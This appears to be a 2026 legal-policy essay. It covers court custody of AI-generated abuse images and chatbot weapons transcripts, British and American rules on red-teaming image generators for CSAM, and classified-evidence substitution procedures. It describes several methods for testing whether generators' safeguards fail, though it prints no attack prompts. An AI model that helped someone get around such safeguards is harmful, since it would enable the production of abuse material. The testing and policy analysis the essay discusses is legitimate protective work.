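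In 2012 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld an order that gave the defence a copy. The defence's expert had sworn that "time limitations and restrictions" at the government facility prevented her from finishing her analysis. The prosecutors did not cross-examine her on the point or call anyone to contradict her. Higginson (2012) wrote in *United States v. Jarman* that the trial judge had therefore made no clear error, but added that inconvenience to an expert, or the complexity of a case, does not make a government facility inadequate.

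The Ninth Circuit considered a weaker complaint in *United States v. Mitchell* in 2018. Albert Mitchell's expert had practically unrestricted access to his hard drives for nearly 20 months, but said that her other commitments, the time required and the expense made it impractical to examine them in official custody. The court followed its 2010 decision in *United States v. Wright*, which held that "budget, timing, and staffing problems" do not entitle the defence to a copy.

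These decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In both cases where the defence got a copy, the prosecutors had offered no evidence that the defence's experts could do their work at the facility. The defence lost where the obstacle was its expert's schedule, preferences or unproven costs. A defence team should therefore try the facility and record exactly what it could not do there. Prosecutors should bring a witness who knows the equipment.

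The approach in *Flinn* is easier to apply consistently, but it can be harsh on a defendant with little money. Hollows observed that even Owen's lower price would be ruinous for almost anyone. Courts will also need to reconsider what equipment is adequate when experts examine AI-generated images. The computer offered to Fischbach had one gigabyte of memory, which was enough for his timeline but would be far too little to run a modern image-analysis model.

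### Which AI-generated images the rule covers

The custody rule uses the definition of child pornography in 18 U.S.C. § 2256(8). The image must show sexually explicit conduct, so nudity alone is not enough. It must also involve a real minor, be indistinguishable from a picture of one, or be altered to make an identifiable minor appear to take part. A person counts as an identifiable minor if somebody used their childhood photograph to make the image, even if they are now an adult.

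| Explicit image | Does it meet the federal definition? | Does § 3509(m) keep it in custody? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a real child, altered with AI | Yes, if the child is identifiable | Yes |
| Wholly generated picture that looks like a photograph | Yes, on the statute's wording | Probably, though a defendant could raise a First Amendment objection |
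| Obvious cartoon or drawing of an invented child | No; only obscenity law applies | No |

A picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Congress excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings from this definition. Whether a generated image goes into custody therefore depends on how it looks, so nobody has to establish first how it was made.

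Prosecutors don't always charge a realistic generated image as child pornography. Steven Anderegg, the defendant in the Seventh Circuit case on home possession, allegedly made hundreds of images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model he ran on his laptop. The government conceded that the images in the charges showed no actual child, and it charged him under a separate obscenity statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A. As Lee explained, the court dismissed only the possession charge. Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending them to a minor, so the images remain evidence.

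By its wording, § 3509(m) should also cover Anderegg's images, because it depends on the material rather than the charge. He could reply that the Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* prevents the government from treating an image as child pornography when it depicts no real child. None of the four custody decisions dealt with that argument. One of the Seventh Circuit judges wrote separately that courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance, according to *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

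The charge changes what the two sides need to examine. Knellinger's charges required images of real minors, so proof that a computer had generated them would have been a defence. In an obscenity case, the jury has to decide whether the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. An expert on image forensics can't answer those questions, and a jury can hardly answer them without seeing the images or a very detailed description.

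If the parties dispute whether an image is child pornography, the judge decides before trial whether it must stay in custody. The jury later decides whether the prosecution has proved every element of the crime. The judge could keep a realistic generated picture in custody as child pornography, and the jury could still acquit the defendant of possessing a picture of a real child because the picture was generated.

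Until someone decides, a court can handle a doubtful image as Hollows did in *Flinn*. The expert could not remove adult or virtual pornography unless he could testify with reasonable certainty that it fell outside the federal definition. This rule requires some extra travel by the defence, but wrongly releasing an illegal image puts it into circulation. Much of the evidence of an AI image's origin will be in prompts, software settings and file records, which contain no pictures and could leave the building under terms like Hollows's.

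### The gap in civil cases

Section 3509(m) applies only in criminal proceedings. Victims can also sue under federal law and claim $150,000 in damages without proving the amount of their loss, but no equivalent statute governs how the parties to a civil suit examine the images. Federal law offers a defence to a possession charge for someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but a plaintiff's lawyer who receives three or more in discovery can't use it.

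The fullest answer so far comes from a lawsuit in which a survivor of child abuse alleged that the companies behind Pornhub had profited from videos of her. In April 2023 her lawyers became concerned that the companies had sent them an illegal image. The companies replied that it was an advertisement and that the advertiser had vouched for the ages of the people in it. They also opposed any procedure for exchanging CSAM, because the criminal statutes have no exception for civil discovery.

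In *Doe v. MG Freesites* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected the idea that Congress would create a right to sue and then make the evidence unobtainable. The court identified three bodies that may lawfully hold child sexual abuse material (CSAM): law enforcement, the courts, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit clearinghouse to which online companies report it. It chose the Alabama attorney general's office to hold the material.

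If the companies had already reported an image, NCMEC would pass the report to the attorney general. The companies would send other suspicious images straight to the attorney general, including ones that users had flagged or whose titles suggested a child. The plaintiff did not have to trust the companies' assurances that these images were legal. If the court found good cause and ordered it, the attorney general could later give the parties sanitized information about the material.

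The companies argued that a law enforcement agency may use NCMEC's reports only for its official duties, which do not include storing evidence for a private lawsuit. The court answered that helping victims obtain damages and an injunction serves to prevent future abuse, and that the attorney general could judge the limits of his own office. That is a broad reading of the statute, and another court might not adopt it. The order also depends on an attorney general who is willing to store the evidence, and it postponed the hardest question, how anyone would review the images.

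Lawsuits over AI-made images have made the gap more pressing. Four people are suing xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, in San José. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), three say Grok altered photographs they had posted on X, and the fourth says her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. The plaintiffs asked Judge Casey Pitts to close the courtroom for any argument that would identify them or discuss sealed exhibits. On July 30 he let them keep using pseudonyms (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026).

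Sealing can work for a picture of an adult. In a May filing about one of the women, xAI's lawyers wrote that the deepfake itself "will remain under seal", according to the University of Georgia's *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity*. In *John Doe v. Saige Star Rowley* (2025), another suit over intimate images, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the parties proposed an ordinary protective order. Both methods work only if the lawyers can lawfully hold the picture. They can't if it meets the definition of child pornography, even if the court seals its own copy.

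xAI has also asked Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. KQED does not name the law xAI relied on, but another part of the same statute, § 3509(k), requires a pause when a child's claim for compensation arises from the same events as a pending criminal case in which the child is the victim. The pause lasts until the criminal case ends in the trial court. The text does not make clear whether it covers an adult suing over pictures made from a childhood photograph. A long pause could also hurt a plaintiff whose evidence sits in a company's logs, so a judge who grants one should first order the company to preserve them.

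The Alabama solution would be awkward here. California's attorney general is already investigating Grok's images, and two other attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over them in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). xAI would have reason to object if an office suing it also held the evidence for private plaintiffs. The court could hold the images itself and appoint a special master to examine them, though no statute expressly protects a special master who does so.

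### What companies must report and keep

An online service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to NCMEC, but has no duty to search for it. Since 2024 the service has also had to preserve the contents of each report for a year. These duties don't cover people who run a model on their own computers, and the developer of an open model may never learn what those people make. In Anderegg's case, Meta made the report after he allegedly sent images over Instagram.

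The duty to preserve a report's contents protects only what the company includes in the report. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) describes another suit, against xAI and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says that one girl's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images from a photograph of her at age 11. The firm alleges that xAI's report to NCMEC contained the innocent original but none of the generated images, nor the internet address where he made them. If that is true, the duty did not protect the most important evidence, and a repository built from NCMEC's files, like Alabama's, would not have it either.

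Companies have also argued that they should delete the images. Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google did so in Meta's *Defendants' Response to Court's Tentative Ruling on Plaintiffs' Motion* (2023), filed in a group of California cases over social media. They accepted a tentative ruling that they preserve everything they report to NCMEC, but resisted keeping more, such as the location of every user who had received a reported image. They said federal law required them to delete the images after reporting them, and that preserving them was pointless because the plaintiffs' lawyers could never lawfully look at them. The Alabama order, issued about five weeks later, weakened the second argument by showing that a court could send the images to somebody else.

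Other courts now deal with preservation early. In the nationwide litigation against the gaming platform Roblox, Judge Seeborg has developed protocols for preserving CSAM, according to PBG Law's *Roblox MDL FAQ*. A judge will probably need a similar protocol in a suit that a survivor filed against xAI on August 26, 2026. She alleges that the company trained Grok on images of her abuse, and she wants the company to destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*. Destroying the images before trial would destroy her evidence, so an official custodian would need copies first.

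xAI may run into the same problem as a plaintiff. It has sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making CSAM with Grok, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported. It could try to prove its case from his prompts and account records, but if he disputes what Grok produced, somebody with legal authority will have to look.

### Could the same custody rule work for weapons text?

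A judge could order a similar arrangement for a chatbot transcript that explains how to make a weapon. Rule 26(c) allows restrictions on discovery in civil cases, and Rule 16(d) allows them in criminal ones. Two features of § 3509(m) are worth borrowing: nobody gets a copy by default, and the restriction lapses if the examiners can't do their work where the material is held.

The arrangement in *Flinn* worked because the expert could leave with everything except the images. But an expert's notes on a weapons recipe may contain the recipe, so someone would have to read the notes before they left the building. Notes also reveal the defence's strategy, which is why Hollows kept the government from seeing them, so the reader would have to be independent of both sides. The reader would also have to know enough chemistry or biology to recognize a dangerous step.

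It would also be harder to decide which material has to stay in the room. Congress could define a realistic image by what an ordinary viewer would see, but an ordinary reader can't tell a working recipe from a useless one, and even two chemists might disagree about whether a passage adds anything to a published textbook. A court could treat every doubtful passage as dangerous, as Hollows treated doubtful pictures, but in a large set of chat logs that might restrict most of the harmless chemistry homework.

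Criminal law bans possession of these images, but usually not of a chatbot transcript about weapons. Even with the lawyers' copy of a transcript in official custody, the chatbot's developer would still have the original, and the user might have another copy on a phone. Custody would limit only the spread caused by the lawsuit, which is still worthwhile when the alternative is sending the transcript to several law firms and their experts.

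Lawyers can argue about an image by describing it, but to show that a chatbot gave someone real help with a weapon, they may need to quote its exact words in briefs, expert reports and questions to witnesses. A guarded room would work for an expert who needs an afternoon to judge how dangerous a transcript is, but much less well for lawyers who had to write a year's worth of filings there.

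## Testing whether a model produces illegal images without breaking the law

The custody rule in § 3509(m) covers images that already exist. Testing whether an image generator will produce CSAM raises a different problem, because the direct test is to ask the model for it. If the safeguards fail, the auditor has made an illegal image and probably stored it, and so may have committed an offence.

Measuring how often the safeguards fail adds to the legal problem, because a precise estimate requires producing many illegal images. When failures are rare, the relative error of the estimated failure rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures the tester has seen. With two illegal images the error is about 70 percent, and reducing it to 10 percent takes about a hundred.

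British law bans making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) however it is made, even if the child is wholly invented. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a 2025 letter to another peer, that companies trying to test whether a model can produce CSAM "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". Most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

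The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity licensed to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online, dealt with 199 reports of AI-made material from January to October 2024 and 426 in the same months of 2025, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The law firm CMS's *UK proposes new law to combat AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2025) reports that cases showing children under three rose from 5 to 92. One report can contain many images. Over the whole of 2025, the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse, according to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). These figures depend on how much material the charity finds, and they don't measure any particular model's failure rate.

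### The British testing defence

The original bill would have let ministers authorise tests only for CSAM. On November 12, 2025, Hanson proposed a wider power that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and chatbots that give advice on grooming. Parliament adopted it as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, and the two sections took effect on June 29.

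The defence does not yet protect anybody, because section 111 only lets the Secretary of State create it through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve first. There was no public sign of any regulations by early December 2026, so a company that generated CSAM during a test could still face prosecution.

The defence can cover making, showing, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, including realistic fakes. It can also cover offences involving drawings and other non-photographic images, and possession of a "child sexual abuse image-generator", a new offence aimed at models that offenders have adapted to make such images.

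The list also includes possessing a "paedophile manual". This allows for tests of whether a chatbot gives grooming advice. It could also matter to people who test image generators, because Parliament has extended the offence to cover guidance on making AI images, and a tester's notes on which prompts got past the safeguards might count as guidance.

Ministers may authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models, according to the government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. AISI expects them to choose only a few organisations. The Act sets no qualifications for testers, so an independent auditor could be eligible. Its definition of testing includes investigating whether someone built or adapted a technology to make illegal images. That would fit the work of a court expert examining a seized model, though ministers would have to agree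 to authorise the expert.

The Act gives much less detail on how testers must behave. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover their costs, and make breaches punishable with a fine. But the Act has no rules on how many images a tester may make, who may look at them, where to store them or when to delete them. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult outside experts on safeguards to prevent leaks, limit the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing. Hanson promised the House of Lords "rigorous oversight", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, but the Act doesn't name an inspector. The Secretary of State will supervise the testing unless the regulations give the job to somebody else.

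Rules on deletion will be hard to write because deleting each image immediately limits the risk of a leak but destroys the best proof that the model failed. A tester could instead keep the prompt, the model version and the random seed (the number that fixes the generator's random choices), so that an authorised person could recreate the image later. But that record would be a set of instructions for making CSAM and would need nearly the same protection as the image.

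In December 2025 AISI also published a safety protocol with Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. According to Thorn (2025), the protocol covers a model's life from training to hosting and moderation. It advises developers on making models harder to misuse, and websites that host other people's models on monitoring, access controls and responding to misuse. It can help companies decide what to do after a test finds a weakness, but it is only guidance and cannot authorise anyone to make an illegal image.

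AISI acknowledges that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because offenders can alter openly available models and run them on their own computers.

### Testers in the United States

American federal law does not protect companies or researchers who test models for CSAM, according to Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The defence for people who hold fewer than three images helps little, because a useful measurement needs far more than two. The Seventh Circuit's ruling on home possession does not protect testers either, because they also have to produce the images. An expert witness in a lawsuit over an image generator runs the same legal risk.

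Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who studies the law on AI-generated CSAM, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Companies that want safer models run a legal risk when they look for weaknesses in them. Few discuss their testing publicly. Anthropic said its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

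The legal uncertainty also slows down people who build detection tools. Thorn's engineers depend on partners that can legally store and review CSAM. When a model performs badly, the engineers have to wait for those partners to tell them why. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said it would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow *safe harbor*, a law that protects people from prosecution if they meet its conditions. The Department of Justice could act faster by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. In 2022, it similarly decided not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw such a letter, or revoke an executive order that made the same promise. Negotiating a private agreement between the department and each company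 would take too long.

A safe harbor might also attract offenders who pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a particular company's employees and contractors. That would be reasonable for a developer's own staff, but it would exclude an auditor working for a regulator or a plaintiff, and it would let the developer decide who may test its model. Congress could avoid both problems by also letting a court or a government agency authorise testers.

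Some states have acted before Congress, though state protections would not stop a federal prosecution. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, and OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" for other states.

Two federal bills deal with related problems but would not protect testers. One, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in their training data, according to Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). The other would shield cloud companies that store CSAM for the police, and went from the Senate to the House in May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). After the scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, Pfefferkorn urged Congress in an opinion piece, summarized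 by Newser, to hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbor.

### Checking the training data

An auditor can check whether a model's training data contained CSAM, without asking the model to produce any, by comparing the files with a list of hashes of known CSAM. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel does, so child-protection organisations also use *perceptual* hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. The auditor needs only the list and never has to look at the original images.

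The best-known example is a 2023 study of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online images and their captions. Developers had used it to train leading image generators, including Stable Diffusion. The index contains links to the images, so anyone training on it had to download them, including any illegal ones.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, led by David Thiel, began with entries that LAION's own software had scored as likely to be unsafe. They had the linked images compared with hashes of known CSAM, then used software to look for similar images missing from the hash lists. The researchers did not view the suspected images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, helped verify them.

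The study found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to an Associated Press story by O'Brien and Hadero. Outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. About one entry in 1.8 million was a suspected image, so a person checking random samples would almost certainly have missed them. LAION took the datasets down when the findings came out.

The researchers called their count "a significant undercount", as quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. Some links had stopped working by the time they checked. Others led to images that were missing from the hash lists, or that LAION's software had wrongly scored as safe.

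Until then, anti-abuse researchers had thought that image generators produced CSAM only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent pictures of children. The study showed that some models had probably trained on images of real abuse as well. It could not show how much difference this made, because it examined only the training data.

The law firm CMS criticises the British scheme for neglecting training data. It argues that models have great difficulty making pictures of things they have never seen, such as a wine glass filled to the brim, which image generators could not draw until recently. Their ability to draw one now weakens the argument, as do preliminary results that the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles described to Mithani. Her team removed about 94 percent of the training images of a concept, such as children, and the model could still produce a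 child wearing glasses. The model may have learned from the remaining 6 percent, so this does not show that complete removal would fail, but nobody can be sure of removing every such image from a dataset of billions.

Clean training data is weak evidence that a model is safe, but it is still worth having, if only because using pictures of real abuse harms the children in them again.

### Testing the parts separately

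Thorn proposes testing the model itself with two separate requests, one for an ordinary picture of a child and one for a picture of a nude adult. If the model can make both, Thorn treats it as capable of making sexual images of children. Neither picture is CSAM, so a tester can repeat the test as often as needed.

The test is inexpensive and low-risk, but it cannot measure safeguards. Two companies whose models can both draw children and nude adults would get the same result, even if one had excellent filters and the other had none. A model that fails to draw one of these may still be unsafe, since an offender with a copy of the weights could train it to do so. The test is therefore more useful to a developer deciding what to leave out of a model before release than to a court deciding whether a particular company was careless.

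A developer could test its prompt filter without making any images by disconnecting the image generator and sending the filter forbidden requests. This would show how many requests the filter lets through, but not whether the generator would have produced something illegal or whether a second filter would have caught the image. An outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation and should get legal advice first, because asking for CSAM might itself count as an attempt to make it.

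Hash matching can't fill this gap, because a newly generated image is not on any list. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the British government describes how border officers can scan a phone for known CSAM in about 15 seconds, and acknowledges that the scan will miss abuse images the police have not yet added to their database.

Software classifiers can look for new material. If Parliament approves rules that the regulator Ofcom finalized in November 2026, large platforms will have to use such tools on publicly shared content (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). An auditor could have a classifier score a generator's outputs and delete them before anybody saw them. That would spare staff from viewing abuse, but the computer would still have made every image. AISI also lists reliable detection of CSAM in model outputs as an unsolved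 technical problem, so the scores would contain errors.

| Method | What it examines | Does it create illegal images? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | The model and its safeguards together | Yes, whenever the safeguards fail | Failures that the tester's prompts do not trigger; later changes to the model |
| Matching hashes | Training data | No | New or unlisted images; anything the model produces |
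| Testing the parts separately | The model's underlying abilities | No | Whether safeguards work; abilities that someone adds later |
| Testing the prompt filter alone | One safeguard | No | What the generator would have made |

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The British scheme lets organisations test models but does not require them to. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the scheme but told the BBC that "this cannot be optional". She wanted the law to require AI developers to use the new power, so that protecting children becomes part of designing any product.

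The government supports the legal defence because it sees the risk of prosecution as the obstacle to testing. Hanson told the Lords that the defence would let companies find weaknesses in their models and design out harmful outputs. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has also rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, saying that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. He was talking about frontier AI in general, but the argument would apply to image generators made abroad.

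A better argument for keeping the scheme small is that if every developer had to test for CSAM directly, many more companies would make and store it, some of them with poor security. But a developer could meet a duty to test by sending its model to one of the few authorised organisations, so the images would never enter its own offices.

Govender's objection is persuasive because a voluntary scheme mostly attracts companies that already care. A developer that volunteers may have to pay a fee and fix any faults it finds, while one that never tests avoids the expense and can say it did not know. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, supports Pfefferkorn's proposal for American testers but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making Grok safer. If so, permission to test would change little at xAI.

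Section 248 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to AI services through regulations, without another Act of Parliament. These could require providers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by December 31, 2026, unless it has put forward draft regulations by then. It should finish the testing defence before imposing this duty, because a company cannot lawfully carry out a direct test without it. The power covers internet services, so it would not apply to someone who downloads a model and runs it at home.

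## Replacing classified details with summaries and admissions

Lawyers can study a dangerous transcript in a guarded room, but at trial they have to tell a jury about it. Federal criminal courts already face this problem with classified documents, and they often solve it by *substitution*. The jury gets a summary of the document, or an admission of the facts it would prove, in place of the original. Congress set out the procedure in the *Classified Information Procedures Act* (1980).

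Information is classified when the government formally decides to keep it secret to protect national security. It is labeled confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its disclosure could do (Reagan, 2013, *Keeping Government Secrets*).

Defendants who knew such secrets could threaten to reveal them at trial, hoping that prosecutors would drop the charges, a tactic lawyers call *graymail*. But some defendants need classified evidence for their defense. In one hijacking case, a Florida court let the defendant use it to argue that the hijacking was a CIA operation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016), the Act helps judges distinguish graymail from a real need for the evidence. It keeps the ordinary rules of evidence but makes the judge apply them before the trial, in private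 if necessary, so the government knows which secrets a prosecution would expose.

### The Act step by step, with an invented transcript

Suppose a bomber got an explosive past a scanner in a government building. Prosecutors charge his friend, who repaired such scanners, with telling him about a weakness in the machine. The repairman denies it. The bomber had used a chatbot that a military laboratory runs for its staff, and one of his conversations is 12 paragraphs long. Paragraph 7, which is classified and which the repairman has never seen, describes the weakness. It is strong evidence for the repairman because it suggests that the bomber may have learned about the weakness from the chatbot instead.

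**Protective order (section 3).** If the government asks, the judge must issue an order protecting the classified information the government gives the defence. The government doesn't have to show good cause, which a civil case would require.

In discovery, prosecutors must give the defence evidence that tends to show innocence, which includes paragraph 7. Under section 4, the judge can let prosecutors delete classified details, summarize them, or admit the facts those details would prove. The government may explain its request in a written statement that only the judge reads. If the judge grants the request, the court seals the statement and keeps it for any appeal. Here the judge might let the government hand over the other 11 paragraphs and a note that paragraph 7 described a weakness in the scanner to the bomber.

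**The defendant's notice (section 5).** A defendant who expects to reveal classified information must notify the court and the prosecutors in writing before the trial. The notice can be brief, but it must let the government work out what damage the disclosure might do. The judge can exclude anything the defendant leaves out. The notice gives prosecutors an early look at the defence's plans. In return, if the judge allows the evidence, the government must normally disclose its rebuttal evidence.

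Under section 6, the government can then ask for a hearing on whether the evidence is relevant and admissible. The hearing is closed if the Attorney General certifies that a public one might reveal secrets. The judge must explain the ruling on each item in writing. Courts disagree about whether the judge may weigh the need for secrecy at this point or must ignore that the evidence is classified.

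Paragraph 7 is plainly relevant, so the government would propose a substitution. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the original would. An admission might read: "Two weeks before the attack, the chatbot told the bomber about the weakness he later used." The repairman's lawyer could base the whole defence on that sentence without the jury learning what the weakness was.

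The same sentence would not be enough if prosecutors argued that the bomber knew details that were missing from paragraph 7 and that only the repairman could have given him. The defence would then have to compare the paragraph with the bomber's plans line by line. The judge could reject the admission and let the government submit a fuller one.

If the government still refuses to let the defence reveal the paragraph, the Attorney General can file an affidavit objecting to disclosure, and the judge must then forbid it. The judge must also dismiss the charges, unless dismissal would not serve the interests of justice. In that case the judge can instead dismiss some of the charges, strike a witness's testimony, or decide a disputed point against the government. For example, the judge might instruct the jury to accept that the bomber learned of the weakness from the chatbot.

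Section 7 of the Act lets the government appeal immediately if the court orders disclosure, penalizes it for refusing to disclose, or denies a protective order. Before trial, the government has 14 days to appeal, and the trial cannot start until the appeals court rules. If the trial has already begun, the appeals court must hear the argument within four days and decide within four more, not counting weekends and holidays. The Act gives defendants no matching right, so the repairman would normally have to wait until after a conviction to challenge a bad summary.

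| | Before the trial | At the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | All 12 paragraphs and the government's private explanation | All 12 paragraphs |
| Defence lawyer with a security clearance | All 12 paragraphs in a secure room, unless the judge allows a summary under section 4 | 11 paragraphs and the admission; the lawyer may not reveal more |
| Repairman | 11 paragraphs and a summary of paragraph 7 | 11 paragraphs and the admission |
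| Jury | Nothing | 11 paragraphs and the admission |
| Public | Nothing from the sealed hearing | The same as the jury |

Jurors may wonder why nobody discusses the details that a summary or admission has replaced. In a 2006 case, the defendant said Israeli secret police had tortured him into confessing, and the U.S. government admitted that the police were authorized to use hoods, handcuffs and shackles in interrogations. The judge drafted an instruction to tell jurors that such statements replaced classified information, that lawyers could not ask about that information, and that the jury should decide how much weight to give the admissions.

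### Who may read the originals

Defence lawyers generally need a security clearance to read classified evidence, so they must pass a background check by the government that is prosecuting their client. If a lawyer cannot get a clearance, the court can appoint another who has one. Magistrate judges and law clerks also need clearances, but jurors and federal judges with lifetime appointments do not.

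The judge appoints a *classified information security officer* to protect the secret evidence on the court's behalf. The officer works for the Justice Department but separately from the prosecutors. Reagan counted nine of these officers in 2013. They keep an inventory of the documents, arrange storage, and help defence lawyers get clearances. Sometimes a safe in the judge's chambers is enough. More sensitive documents go into a *sensitive compartmented information facility*, or SCIF, a room or building that meets strict construction and access rules. Lawyers may have to read the evidence there, and can write about it only on approved computers.

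If a defence filing might contain secrets, the lawyers give it to the officer under seal. The officer reviews it with the agency responsible for the information and should release it to the public if nothing in it is classified. After the appeals end, the court's classified material goes to the Justice Department for storage. This arrangement would suit a weapons transcript better than the protective order in the authors' lawsuits, which lets law firms keep archival copies indefinitely. These procedures are also expensive, and in these criminal cases the executive branch pays the government's costs, including any construction.

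A lawyer's clearance does not let the client read the evidence. In a case about the bombings of U.S. embassies in East Africa, cleared lawyers could not share everything they had read with a defendant who had no clearance. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the restriction in 2008, partly because the lawyers could still discuss the relevant facts with him. This arrangement is reasonable when the client has nothing to add, but the repairman might be the only person on his side who could recognize that paragraph 7 describes a different model of scanner.

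### Moussaoui and the absent witnesses

Prosecutors charged Zacarias Moussaoui with conspiracies connected to the September 11 attacks and sought the death penalty. He wanted testimony from three captured al Qaeda members who, he said, could show that he had no part in the attacks. The trial judge ordered remote video depositions, in which the witnesses would be questioned under oath before trial. The government refused to produce them and instead offered written statements based on summaries of intelligence reports about what they had said.

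The trial judge rejected the government's draft statements and ruled out the death penalty. She also barred prosecutors from suggesting that Moussaoui was involved in the attacks or knew about them. The government appealed, and in *United States v. Moussaoui* (2004) the Fourth Circuit agreed that the witnesses could help Moussaoui and that the drafts were inadequate. The drafts left out helpful information from one witness and added an incriminating inference that his statements did not support. But the court held that better substitutions were possible, and it cancelled the penalties so that the parties could write them.

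Under the court's instructions, Moussaoui's lawyers would choose passages from the summaries, keeping the exact wording as far as possible. The government could add a passage only if it explained or clarified one the defence had chosen. The judge would settle disputes and compile the result. Jurors would learn that the statements came from reports made over weeks or months, and that the prosecution team had some input into the process that produced them.

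Moussaoui had lost the chance to ask the witnesses about anything missing from the reports. The court replied that a substitution need not have every benefit of a deposition, as long as it does not materially disadvantage the defendant. It also thought the reports were reliable enough, because the officials who wrote them had a pressing need for accurate information to prevent further attacks.

That is a good reason to think the reports were honest, but not that they were complete. The court acknowledged that the officials recorded only what had intelligence value and so might have left out something that helped Moussaoui, though it considered this unlikely. Moussaoui later pleaded guilty, so no jury used the statements to decide whether he was guilty.

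The Act did not apply, because its rules on substitution cover documents in discovery and secrets the defence wants to reveal, not access to witnesses. The court borrowed the Act's standard anyway, which gives other judges some support for using substitutions where the Act does not apply. A chatbot transcript should be easier to summarize fairly than an interrogation, because the judge can compare the summary with the exact words. The judge would still need to check that the log was complete.

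### Rosen and the evidence the public could not see

Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, former officials of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, faced charges of conspiring to pass on national defence information. The government wanted jurors to see most of the classified evidence in full while the public saw an edited version. Under this method, called the *silent witness rule*, a witness points to a page and line, and the jurors read the passage to themselves.

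In *United States v. Rosen*, the government proposed that witnesses use code names such as "Country A", with the codes changing from one alleged disclosure to another. Jurors would hear secret recordings through headphones while the public heard static. Judge T.S. Ellis of the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the plan in April 2007. He held that a substitution under the Classified Information Procedures Act must be the same for the jury and the public, and that the plan would close the central part of the trial to the public without evidence of the specific harm each disclosure would do.

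Ellis also thought the plan was unfair to the defence. Rosen and Weissman wanted to show that the supposed secrets were already in news reports, and their lawyers could hardly discuss small differences between two passages without saying what was in them. The codes would confuse jurors. Telling jurors to keep the evidence secret would also suggest that it deserved secrecy, which the government had to prove.

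A trial about a weapons transcript could run into the same difficulty. If the parties disagreed about whether a chatbot had revealed anything dangerous, headphones and coded testimony would suggest to the jury that it had. Under the silent witness rule, every juror would also read the full instructions, with only a judge's order to stop them from repeating what they read, so a good summary would protect the instructions better.

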